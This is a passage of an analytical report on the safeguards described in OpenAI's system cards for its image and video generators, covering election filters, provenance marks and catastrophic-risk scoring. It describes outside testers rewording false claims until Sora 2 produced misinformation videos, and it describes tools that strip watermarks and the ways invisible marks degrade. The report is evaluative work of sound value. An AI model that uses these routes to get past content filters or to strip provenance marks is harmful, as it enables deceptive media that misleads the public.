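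Misleading pictures are hard to prevent because often only the caption makes them misleading. The Sora card gives the example of a protest scene. It may be fine in a film, but someone could also post it as footage of a real protest. There is no way to tell which will happen when the scene is generated, and OpenAI concludes that trying to prevent every such misuse would be neither practical nor advisable.

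OpenAI used a language model to read each request, including any uploaded pictures or video, and block the output if it seemed to show fraud or other illegal or unethical conduct in an election. The system also checked one frame per second of the finished video. On about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the roughly 500 prompts were deceptive, so we can't tell from the two percentages how often the filter blocked harmless ones. The smallest counts that fit both percentages are 113 deceptive prompts, of which the filter caught 111, and 14 false alarms. In that case, it wrongly blocked 14 of about 387 harmless prompts, or 3.6%. Doubling or tripling all three counts fits equally well. If they are tripled, the filter wrongly blocked 42 of about 161 harmless prompts, or 26%, which would seriously hinder people making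 legitimate political content such as civics videos.

A language model probably wrote these prompts, since OpenAI used GPT-4 for the synthetic data in its Sora tests. Model-written prompts tend to have a more obvious purpose than a propagandist's would, so recall may be lower in practice.

### Twenty false claims

OpenAI reports that Sora 2's safeguards against "violative political persuasion" stopped 95.52% of the forbidden videos and let 98.67% of the permitted ones through. It doesn't define the category or say how many videos it tested. These percentages could have come from as few as 67 forbidden videos, with three missed, and 75 permitted ones, with one blocked.

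Two weeks after the launch, Rubinson and Chomnalez ran their own test. They took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database, all spread between 24 September and 10 October 2025. They left out six others that centred on named public officials, because Sora 2 was known to refuse those. They typed each claim into Sora 2 as a plain statement, and if it refused, they tried up to two other wordings.

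| Result | Claims, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Video made at the first attempt | 11 |
| Video made after rewording | 5 |
| Refused every time | 4 |

Sora 2 made a video for 16 of the 20 false claims, or 80%. With so few claims, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading the claim. Others showed the invented event, such as an immigration officer detaining a toddler. Sora 2 made videos for all five of the claims that came from Russian influence operations.

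The testers' 80% success rate and OpenAI's 4.5% miss rate measure different things. OpenAI counted videos that broke its rule on political persuasion, while Rubinson and Chomnalez counted any video that supported a false claim, including the claim that a soft-drink company had dropped its sponsorship of the Super Bowl. A video of that claim could embarrass the company, but it may fall outside OpenAI's definition of political persuasion. The testers also had three attempts at each claim.

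Three of the Russian claims alleged fraud in Moldova's parliamentary election, including one about officials tearing up ballots. OpenAI had built the first Sora's election filter to stop this kind of video. Even with three independent attempts at each claim, all three would get past a filter with 98.23% recall only about once in 7,000 tests. Either Sora 2 didn't use that filter, or the filter worked much worse on real disinformation than on synthetic prompts. OpenAI doesn't mention an election filter in the Sora 2 card.

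In OpenAI's defence, the claims were at most three weeks old, so a model trained earlier couldn't have learned that they were false. A German official signing an agreement on migrants is an ordinary scene. To refuse it reliably, Sora 2 would have had to check the news or refuse every realistic news broadcast, and refusing them all would rule out a good deal of drama and comedy. The four refusals look more like reactions to sensitive topics than like fact-checking. Two concerned medical claims, one was about the National Guard using pepper spray on protesters, and one was a conspiracy theory about an attack on a synagogue. Rubinson and Chomnalez couldn't tell why Sora 2 refused these and not the others.

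OpenAI said that its policies forbid misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse. By then, three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters had reached millions of views. Many viewers believed the videos were real, even though they still carried the Sora watermark.

Other researchers had similar results. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, summarises a Guardian report in which misinformation researchers called Sora's safeguards "not real" after making videos of bomb scares and mass shootings. This is weaker evidence than the NewsGuard test because there is no count of attempts.

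### Political pictures in Images 2.0 and 2.5

The breakdown of results by subject in the Images 2.5 card includes a row for political content. The counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages, which all fit a set of 282 prompts.

| Model | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% (255) | 9.2% (26) | 0.35% (1) |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% (256) | 8.5% (24) | 0.71% (2) |
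| Images 2.0 | 89.4% (252) | 9.6% (27) | 1.06% (3) |

A drop from three unsafe pictures to one is far too small to count as progress, and OpenAI doesn't mark it as significant. Even if Sunburst's one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, the models differed on only two prompts, and chance alone would put both in the same model's favor half the time.

About nine in ten of these hostile prompts produced a picture that the grader rated safe, compared with one in ten sexual prompts. The models may be good at turning a smear into something harmless, but the grader may also be more lenient about politics, where much depends on what a viewer would believe. OpenAI doesn't publish the pictures, so outsiders can't check. As with sexual pictures, OpenAI may have counted some of the worst fakes of real people under "other".

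A journalist's experience with Images 2.0 suggests that a determined user could make political deepfakes of the kind that OpenAI said its safeguards would help to stop. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes the journalist's account from the week after the launch. It describes fake pictures of FBI agents leading Elon Musk away, world leaders in medical emergencies and American politicians wearing Nazi paraphernalia. The journalist doesn't seem to have counted failed attempts, so there is no rate to compare with the 1.06%.

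The journalist found other fakes more realistic than any of these, and most of those fakes showed no people. The journalist made more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort. In 2023, DALL·E 3's testers had dismissed forged documents because other software made better ones.

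## How do the cards propose to show that a picture or video was made by AI?

OpenAI can't block every misleading picture, so it also tries to make its pictures and videos traceable. Evidence of where a file came from, and whether AI made it, is called provenance. In the Sora card, OpenAI says it made provenance a priority because many of the risks depend on context, and it lists provenance as one of its measures against persuasive fake videos.

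In July 2023, before DALL·E 3 came out, OpenAI signed voluntary commitments released by the White House, including one to develop ways for users to tell whether AI had made a picture or recording. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI reports only that it is developing methods to detect the model's images. The later cards list four kinds of tool.

| Generator | Signed metadata | Visible watermark | Invisible watermark | Internal tools |
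|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Added in early 2024 | None listed | None listed | Detector announced after the card |
| Sora | Yes | Animated, but optional for paying users | None listed | Reverse video search |
| 4o image generation | Yes | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| Sora 2 | Yes | Moving, on downloaded videos | None listed | Yes, for video and audio |
| Images 2.0 | Yes | None listed | Yes, unnamed | Yes |
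| Images 2.5 | Yes | None listed | SynthID | None listed |

The Images 2.6 card also covers provenance, according to OpenAI's summary. A current OpenAI help article lists signed metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, as the marks on the company's images.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture. OpenAI's metadata follows C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard, so a C2PA record doesn't necessarily mean AI made the picture.

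When the generator finishes a picture, software computes a short fingerprint of the file's contents. It stores the fingerprint in a record with details such as the tool and the date, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the corresponding public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches the fingerprint. The check fails if someone changes the picture or attaches the record to a different one.

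The record can also include edits. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a user generates an image of a caterpillar and then asks ChatGPT to give it a Santa hat. The updated record shows both the original generation and the edit.

The whole record is easy to remove, even though its signature is hard to forge. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, and many websites delete metadata when someone uploads a file. OpenAI announced the metadata for DALL·E 3 on 6 February 2024, four months after the card. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Announces Watermark For Authenticating DALL-E 3 Images*, OpenAI warned at the same time that most social media platforms remove such data.

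A valid OpenAI signature is therefore strong evidence that a picture came from OpenAI, but a missing one is very weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose half of the pictures a journalist checks came from OpenAI, and 80% of those have lost their metadata. Out of 100 pictures, 40 from OpenAI and 50 from elsewhere will have no OpenAI signature. A missing signature therefore lowers the chance that a picture came from OpenAI only from 50% to 44%.

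By the time of Images 2.0, OpenAI had joined C2PA's Conformance Program. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says this gives platforms a trusted way to read the records and pass them on. OpenAI's participation doesn't oblige any platform to do so.

### Visible watermarks

A visible watermark is the only one of these marks that viewers can see without a special tool. Sora put an animated watermark on its videos by default, but paying users could download copies without it. OpenAI allowed this after artists in the early-access programme explained how the watermark limited their work. These copies still carried C2PA metadata, but that was easy to lose, so a paying user could unintentionally end up with an unmarked video.

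For Sora 2, OpenAI promised a moving watermark on every video downloaded from the website or app. The movement makes the watermark harder to crop out because it doesn't stay at one edge of the frame. OpenAI limited its list of provenance measures to its own products, so the promise doesn't cover videos that other companies generate through the API.

The main threat to a visible watermark is software that paints over it with a guess at what was underneath. Tutorials on removing Sora's watermark appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of Sora 2's release, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). Jeremy Carrasco, who makes videos exposing fakes, told Axios that some tools left almost no trace, especially on simple videos. Rubinson and Chomnalez tried only one free tool, which took about four minutes, and they don't report a success rate. Even so, one working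 tool is enough for someone who wants to spread a fake.

NewsGuard found that chatbots, too, were much worse at recognising Sora videos without the watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that ChatGPT failed on 92% of the videos without the watermark and 7.5% with it, so it evidently depended heavily on the logo. Even with the watermark, Grok failed on 30%, while Gemini recognised them all. Grok took one marked clip, about fighter jets for Iran, for a report by "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. General chatbots aren't purpose-built detectors, but many people will ask them whether a video is real.

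OpenAI's system cards for its image generators list no visible watermark. In a help article, OpenAI suggests that users who want one ask for it in their prompt, but this doesn't stop users who intend to deceive from leaving it out.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so a screenshot copies it along with everything else. In a simple version, the software makes each pixel one step brighter or darker, on a scale of 256, following a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. To look for the mark, a detector measures each pixel's brightness relative to the picture's average, multiplies it by the matching +1 or −1, and averages the results over all N pixels:

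score = (1/N) × sum of (pattern × brightness)

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. The mark adds 1 to the sum for every pixel, which raises the score to about 1. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, chance moves the score by about 50/√N for a picture with N pixels, or 0.05 for a million pixels. A score of 1 is 20 times as large as that, so it almost certainly means the picture is marked.

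If someone crops the picture to 100 by 100 pixels, N falls to 10,000 and the chance variation rises to 0.5. A score of 1 is then only twice the chance variation, and about 2% of unmarked pictures would score at least that high. Raising the score required for detection would reduce those false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the marked pictures.

Compression weakens the mark in another way, because it saves space partly by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and a faint watermark is made of such detail. A stronger pattern would survive better but might become visible. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern like this one. Training can make a mark more resistant to common edits, but SynthID still has to balance strength against visibility.

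In the Images 2.0 card of April 2026, OpenAI describes its new watermark as "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific" but doesn't name it. Four weeks later, it announced that it was adding SynthID to its images, and in the Images 2.5 card it names SynthID as the watermark for ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI doesn't say whether the April watermark was already SynthID.

SynthID and C2PA can complement each other because they fail in different ways. C2PA metadata can carry a detailed history but doesn't survive a screenshot, while a SynthID watermark may survive one but carries much less information. OpenAI says watermarks can be more durable than metadata, but its help article warns that compression, cropping, noise and format changes can all degrade them. OpenAI describes the watermark as "robust", but neither document gives a survival rate for any of these changes.

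At 4 billion images a week, if ordinary sharing destroyed both marks on just 1% of them, 40 million images a week could no longer be traced this way.

### Internal search and detection tools

For Sora, OpenAI built a reverse video search tool for its investigators. OpenAI doesn't explain how the tool works, but mentions further research into "reverse embedding search". An embedding is a description in numbers, like the ones CLIP produces. In a typical system of this kind, the company stores an embedding of every video it generates. When an investigator submits a suspicious clip, the software computes the clip's embedding and looks for stored ones close to it.

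Such a search needs no mark in the file, so it can work after someone has removed the watermark and metadata. But heavy editing can change a video's embedding too much for it to match the original, and a company can't find a video if it has kept no record of it. OpenAI says the tool lets its staff judge "with high confidence" whether Sora made a video, but doesn't report how often they are right. A journalist couldn't use the tool to check a suspicious clip.

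The DALL·E 3 detector is a classifier that judges from the picture alone whether DALL·E 3 made it. OpenAI announced it on 19 October 2023, about two weeks after publishing the card. *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* reports over 99% accuracy on unmodified images and over 95% after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression, or after someone pasted text or pieces of real photographs onto small parts of the image. OpenAI added that the detector could show only that DALL·E had probably made an image.

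OpenAI explains why it began with a classifier in *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), a case study it wrote for the non-profit Partnership on AI. It considered metadata too easy to remove, even for unsophisticated users, and had similar doubts about watermarks. A classifier was more durable, but OpenAI would have to decide who could use it.

OpenAI also had in mind the recent failure of its classifier for AI-written text, which it released in January 2023. It withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy and concerns that people were relying on it for important decisions. OpenAI had stated the classifier's limitations clearly, but concluded that users may not take such warnings into account.

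In May 2024 OpenAI invited researchers and journalism non-profits to apply for access to the image detector. It also published more useful figures, this time separating detections from false alarms.

| Images tested | Share flagged as DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Made by DALL·E 3 | About 98% |
| Not made by AI | Under about 0.5% |
| Made by other AI models | About 5–10% |

A news agency might check 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL·E 3, 1,000 from other AI generators and 8,900 from no AI tool. The detector would flag 98 of the DALL·E 3 pictures, 50 to 100 of those from other generators, and up to 45 of those made without AI. If it flagged 45 pictures made without AI, only 40% to 51% of all flagged pictures would come from DALL·E 3, although about 77% to 81% would come from some AI model. The detector would therefore be much more useful for finding pictures to investigate than for proving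 which company's model made them.

OpenAI found that compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect on the detector, but some other changes reduced its performance. These results come from an internal test of an early version of the detector and apply to DALL·E 3, not to later generators.

In May 2026 OpenAI opened a public preview of a tool that checks an uploaded image for OpenAI's C2PA record and SynthID watermark. The tool doesn't analyze the picture's appearance, so it can't identify an OpenAI image once both marks are gone. If it finds neither mark, the result is inconclusive. In July OpenAI extended the tool to audio and gave developers access through an API.

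OpenAI's help article says a positive result doesn't show that a picture is accurate or unedited, or who made it. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph of a bombed hospital. The edited copy would normally carry OpenAI's marks, and anyone who wanted to deny the bombing could cite them as evidence that the picture was fake. The edit history in the C2PA record might clear up the confusion, but only if the record survived.

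### The missing test results

The cards for Sora, 4o image generation, Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no detection or false-positive rates for any of these provenance tools, and no test of whether a mark survives cropping or compression. The same cards give detailed scores for OpenAI's content filters. OpenAI's only figures for detecting its own images are for DALL·E 3, and it published them in separate posts.

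OpenAI could reasonably keep some details private, since people could use a list of the exact edits that defeat a watermark to remove it. But publishing a few overall rates would help them little. OpenAI could report how many marked images its tool still recognises after a screenshot, after ordinary compression and after a crop to half the picture, and how many unmarked photographs it flags by mistake. Attackers can already test edits with the public tool, but a newspaper editor has no easy way to learn how often the tool fails.

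### Do social platforms keep and show the marks?

Even a mark that survives every edit is of little use to someone scrolling through a feed unless the platform reads it and displays a label. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled only 169 of the 516 posts (33%). Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

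The reporters repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

The outcome depended on the platform, how the tester made the file and even the device used to upload it. Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit.

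OpenAI's files did much better than these averages on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube. *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by IPTC, which sets technical standards for the press, reports that all three platforms labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Their failures must therefore have involved Google's or Meta's tools. Meta, for example, didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to images from its own AI website. The results on these platforms are good evidence that OpenAI's marks work when nobody tampers with them and the platform looks for them.

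It doesn't show what happens after someone takes a screenshot of a file or sends it through a messaging app, which is how many fakes spread. In a separate test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* found that only one of the eight apps told users the video wasn't real.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms use C2PA data internally but don't display it. That might help their moderators, but it doesn't show users which pictures and videos were made by AI.

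### The laws in California and the European Union

Both California and the European Union now have laws on marking AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It applies to generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in the generated content, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public tool for detecting their own system's output.

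OpenAI's verification tool was available before that date, but many of its competitors were not ready. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published on 12 August, found that seven of the providers it examined seemed to have no dedicated public tool. Among those that had one, only one tool recognised every image from its own company's generator. OpenAI's advice to ask for a visible mark in the prompt may not be enough, because the Act requires such marks to be very hard to remove where technically feasible, and a line of text in the corner of a picture is easy to crop out.

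In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of AI generators to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, video, audio and text. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, with a lighter duty for obvious art and satire. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's website. The site's description of them as a requirement to label all AI-generated or modified content is too broad, because Article 50 has exceptions, including one for tools that only help with standard editing.

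The date may be later for older generators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market extra time to meet the machine-readable marking requirement. Images 2.0, released in April 2026, could have benefited from such a delay, but Images 2.5 and 2.6 came out after August. OpenAI has committed to the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, and in October 2026 it announced it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the Act.

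An amendment California passed in October 2025 also sets rules for large platforms. From 1 January 2027, they must detect standard provenance data in uploaded files and show it to users. They may not knowingly remove it. Many more of the people who see OpenAI's images would then see the information in the hidden marks, if the marks are still there when someone uploads the file.

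## Why were the generators of 2023 to 2025 not scored for catastrophic risk?

OpenAI published no catastrophic risk ratings for DALL·E 3, Sora, 4o image generation or Sora 2, and what it said about the omission changed with almost every document. The Sora card presents watermarks and metadata partly as a defence against persuasion, one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that OpenAI tracked at the time. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o in all four categories four months before the Sora card.

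### Four categories and four levels

The categories come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023. It concerns risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI defined four levels for each category: low, medium, high and critical. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower.

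| Category | Example of medium | Example of high |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Saves attackers more than half their time on key tasks | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps experts to create a known threat | Helps people with basic training to create a threat |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person who can change opinion across a whole country |
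| Model autonomy | Reliably carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources | Does open-ended research that brings self-improvement significantly closer |

OpenAI planned to rate each model with and without its safeguards. For the rating without safeguards, testers would use the most dangerous version they could make, including by training the model further for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower.

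OpenAI promised to run its tests for catastrophic risk as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". Its examples were a major algorithmic breakthrough and a more than twofold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. These examples fit a language model that becomes larger or more capable, but they leave unclear whether OpenAI should repeat the tests when an existing model starts to produce a new kind of output, such as pictures.

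OpenAI didn't exempt image or video generators. Its definition of persuasion covers "static and interactive" content, and it gives a highly polished podcast as an example of persuasive content that normally takes a lot of human effort. But its sample tests for persuasion mention only articles, conversations, emails and computer code, not pictures or videos.

### DALL·E 3 and the inaccurate weapons

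The DALL·E 3 card came out eleven weeks before the framework, so OpenAI had no risk levels to apply. OpenAI did ask experts to test whether the model could help someone develop, obtain or spread chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The experts tried to get the model to produce diagrams and visual instructions, and found minimal risk.

OpenAI explains this partly by the system's refusals and partly by the difficulty of getting materials and laboratory equipment, which a drawing doesn't supply. It also stresses that the testers found errors of chemistry, biology and physics in the pictures, and it prints two examples: a cutaway drawing of a chemical bomblet and the molecule of a nerve agent. The molecule's structure is in ordinary reference works, so even a correct drawing would have been little help. But a model that gets a published structure wrong is unlikely to get a difficult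 procedure right. OpenAI doesn't report how many requests the testers made or how many the system refused.

Materials will stay hard to get however well a model draws, but inaccuracy is a much less durable protection because every developer of image models is trying to eliminate it. Within 18 months, OpenAI described its next image generator as able to produce readable text and instructional diagrams, so the company could no longer rely on the finding that DALL·E 3's images were inaccurate.

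The testers didn't focus on self-replication or the use of software tools, because OpenAI judged that DALL·E 3 made no meaningful difference to those risks. That seems right, since a model that only produces pictures has no obvious way to copy itself.

### Sora's section without a score

Of the four documents, only Sora's system card has a section on the framework. In it, OpenAI says it has no evidence that Sora poses significant risk in cybersecurity, weapons or autonomy. It argues that these risks come from models that can work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, and that a video generator could not.

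This argument is convincing for cybersecurity and autonomy, for the same reason as with DALL·E 3, but less so for weapons. OpenAI had thought the question worth testing for still images, but it describes no such test for Sora, even though a video can show a procedure in motion. Sora would probably have done this badly, since OpenAI's card for its successor lists accurate physics among the things that were difficult to achieve with earlier video models. Still, "we have no evidence" is a weaker assurance when no test is reported.

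OpenAI concedes that Sora could pose a risk from persuasion, through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access). It lists its safeguards, such as the block on well-known public figures and the provenance tools, but doesn't say whether the risk was low, medium or high, with or without them.

Under the framework, OpenAI could release Sora only if its persuasion risk was medium or lower after safeguards. The company may have made that judgment internally, since it promised in the framework to show such decisions to its staff and board but not to publish a rating for every model. Readers of the card have to trust that the judgment was made. OpenAI also had a version of Sora suited to a worst-case test, because the one outside testers used in early 2024 lacked the finished product's safeguards.

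### GPT-4o's scores and a footnote

For 4o image generation, three months after Sora, OpenAI instead relied on ratings it had already published in its *GPT‑4o System Card* on 8 August 2024.

| Category | Rating | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
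| Biological threats | Low | Scored 69% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Its text beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Model autonomy | Low | Failed all 100 trials of tasks that required it to replicate and adapt on its own |

GPT-4o's overall rating was medium, because OpenAI used the highest of the four.

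OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by showing people political articles and chatbots. Its text was no more persuasive overall than text by professional writers, but it won three of the comparisons, which was enough to raise its persuasion rating to just above low. Its voice was rated low. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for a conversation with a person. A recorded clip of GPT-4o shifted them by 6.08%, compared with 7.82% for a human recording. A week later, these effects had almost disappeared, and the largest, for human conversation, was 1.78%.

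The March 2025 addendum on image generation addressed catastrophic-risk scoring only in a footnote, where OpenAI stated that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond the original ones for GPT-4o.

The original tests, however, used text, with audio added for persuasion. GPT-4o could already produce pictures in the summer of 2024, and 65 people used a version that did so in one phase of the outside testing. They looked for new abilities and ways past the safeguards, which isn't the same as running the tests behind the ratings. The ratings of August 2024 therefore describe what GPT-4o knew and what it could do with words and speech, and they can cover pictures only by inference.

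The same addendum makes that inference harder to accept, because the change in capability it describes does not seem trivial. OpenAI calls the new generator "significantly more capable" than DALL·E, says its abilities create risks in ways that earlier models could not, and warns that without safety controls it could provide "schematics and instructions for making weapons".

The two statements can be reconciled, because most weapons aren't catastrophic in the framework's sense. A drawing of a home-made gun could get someone killed without leading to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dealt with weapons under its ordinary content policy, in the category of illicit instructions, but it doesn't say which weapons it meant. If they included chemical weapons, the warning falls within a category that OpenAI had just declined to test again.

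### The revision of April 2025

Three weeks after that launch, OpenAI replaced the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "research category", as did parts of the old autonomy category, but persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI uses the "research category" label for possible severe harms that it wants to study before it sets thresholds for them.

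OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no operational role, and kept High and Critical. A generator below High would therefore no longer be rated low or medium.

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, and it must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

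OpenAI writes that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. Measurability can't be the only problem, since OpenAI had measured GPT-4o's persuasiveness in some detail. Persuasion more likely fails the criteria of newness and permanence, because propaganda existed long before 2021 and people can correct a false belief, though not always in time.

The company argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on the C2PA metadata standard and its support for provenance laws in Florida and California. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would also address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well do more good than a rating, which doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but they don't measure whether the next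 model is more persuasive than the last. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) points out that recent models had already risen to medium when OpenAI stopped checking.

Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) returned to part of the subject in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers "harmful manipulation" and explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

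The rule on when to test also changed. The new version applies to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a report on its safeguards. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI releases to the public, and any significant new feature that means a model's earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

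The new wording is better than the old, because it at least recognises that a feature can change a model's risks. But it probably wouldn't have covered 4o image generation. A model is rated High for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low on the old scale, so it could have argued that an image feature had no plausible chance of raising the model to High.

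*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the policy requests evaluations without requiring any, and leaves the chief executive to decide whether they happen. This is a strict reading, because OpenAI does write that every covered model undergoes a set of automated tests before release. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions and can make them without the advisory group. The framework also gives outsiders no way to insist on an explanation of why a particular generator wasn't tested.

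### Sora 2 and the missing explanation

OpenAI's Sora 2 card, published in September 2025, does not mention the Preparedness Framework. The omission is consistent with the framework's new rules, since OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion and few people would think a video generator could plausibly reach High in biology, hacking or AI research. The rules also commit OpenAI to publishing its results for major releases, so the omission suggests that OpenAI considered Sora 2 to be outside the framework altogether.

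The Sora 2 card doesn't show whether OpenAI made a decision about scoring the model for catastrophic risk. One sentence would have been enough, and OpenAI had already included a footnote for 4o. The GPT-5 card, released that August, explains how OpenAI decided to treat the model's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence. OpenAI can consistently be more careful with a model that answers biology questions than with one that makes videos, but the Sora 2 card doesn't explain whether that was its reasoning.

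The Sora 2 card still uses the word "persuasion", but only for the score for blocking forbidden political videos. In the 2023 framework, persuasion meant how far a model's output would change people's minds. The blocking score doesn't measure that, because a filter could stop 95% of forbidden videos however convincing the other 5% were.

### Can a tested text model vouch for its pictures?

The argument for exempting 4o image generation is better than a footnote makes it look. The generator is part of GPT-4o, so if the model can't explain a dangerous step in words, it probably can't draw the step correctly either. For the biology test, OpenAI even trained a special version that answered risky questions without refusing, so the low rating reflects what the model knew and not just its good manners. As for hacking and autonomy, a picture can't run a command on a computer. (It could imitate a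 bank's login page, but the framework of 2023 counted that sort of trick under persuasion.)

None of this explains why Sora and Sora 2 weren't scored. They were standalone video models, and OpenAI doesn't cite any text model's ratings in place of theirs, so their exemption has to rest on what a video can and can't do.

Even for 4o, having knowledge is different from being able to convey it. A good diagram can make written instructions for assembling a wardrobe much easier to follow, even if the words contain all the same information. OpenAI made this point when promoting the product. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says that people have always used images to "communicate, persuade, and analyze", and not just as decoration. The GPT-4o card also notes that "much scientific knowledge is contained in figures". GPT-4o could sometimes interpret such figures, for instance by recognising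 contamination in a bacterial culture, though it often made mistakes.

OpenAI could have settled the question by extending an experiment it had already designed. In its 2024 biology test, it randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o or with the version that didn't refuse. It could have added a group that used the same model with pictures. If the novices in that group had done no better than those with text alone, the result would have supported the footnote.

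A worse result probably would not have stopped the launch. The rules then in force allowed release at a medium rating, so images would have had to raise the biology rating two levels, from low to high, before OpenAI needed stronger safeguards. That seems unlikely for a model that was still unreliable at reading scientific figures. The decision to launch was therefore reasonable as far as biology goes, even though the evidence for it was indirect. But when OpenAI did test an image model for biological risk, with Images 2.0 in April 2026, it had no comparable result from 2025 to show how quickly the risk was growing.

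### What a persuasion rating would have measured

The lack of a score is harder to justify for persuasion, which was the category most relevant to video and the one risk that OpenAI conceded for Sora. OpenAI also had a way to test it. The company had played recorded clips to survey participants to test GPT-4o's voice, and it could have shown participants Sora's 20-second videos instead.

I wouldn't expect that study to have found a catastrophic risk, and neither would most readers of the GPT-4o results. A high rating for persuasion required a model to match someone who can sway a whole country. GPT-4o's clips were less persuasive than human ones, and their effect was gone within a week.

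Such a study would also have missed the main danger of realistic video. The GPT-4o tests measured how much an argument or a conversation changed people's political opinions, but a fake video usually works by convincing people that something happened, without needing to argue for anything. Viewers could believe a fake riot was real without changing their minds about immigration, and the generator would then appear harmless in a survey of their opinions. A more useful test would mix real and generated clips, ask people what they think happened, and ask again after showing them a correction.

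Timing also matters, because an effect that fades in a week is usually a minor problem but could be a serious one just before an election or during a military crisis. We can learn little about either case from an average over thousands of survey participants. OpenAI can reasonably argue that such harm would still fall short of thousands of deaths, and so doesn't belong in a framework for catastrophes. It is harder to defend leaving the question out of the Sora cards too, where OpenAI reports how often its filters stop deceptive political videos but not how many viewers would believe the ones that get through.

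## What changed when OpenAI tested image models for biological and cyber risk in 2026?

OpenAI first published a Preparedness Framework assessment of an image generator in April 2026, in the Images 2.0 card. Five months later, it gave Images 2.5 a different kind of test, which also covered cybersecurity.

| | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology test | Expert review of pictures | Language-model tests, answered in pictures |
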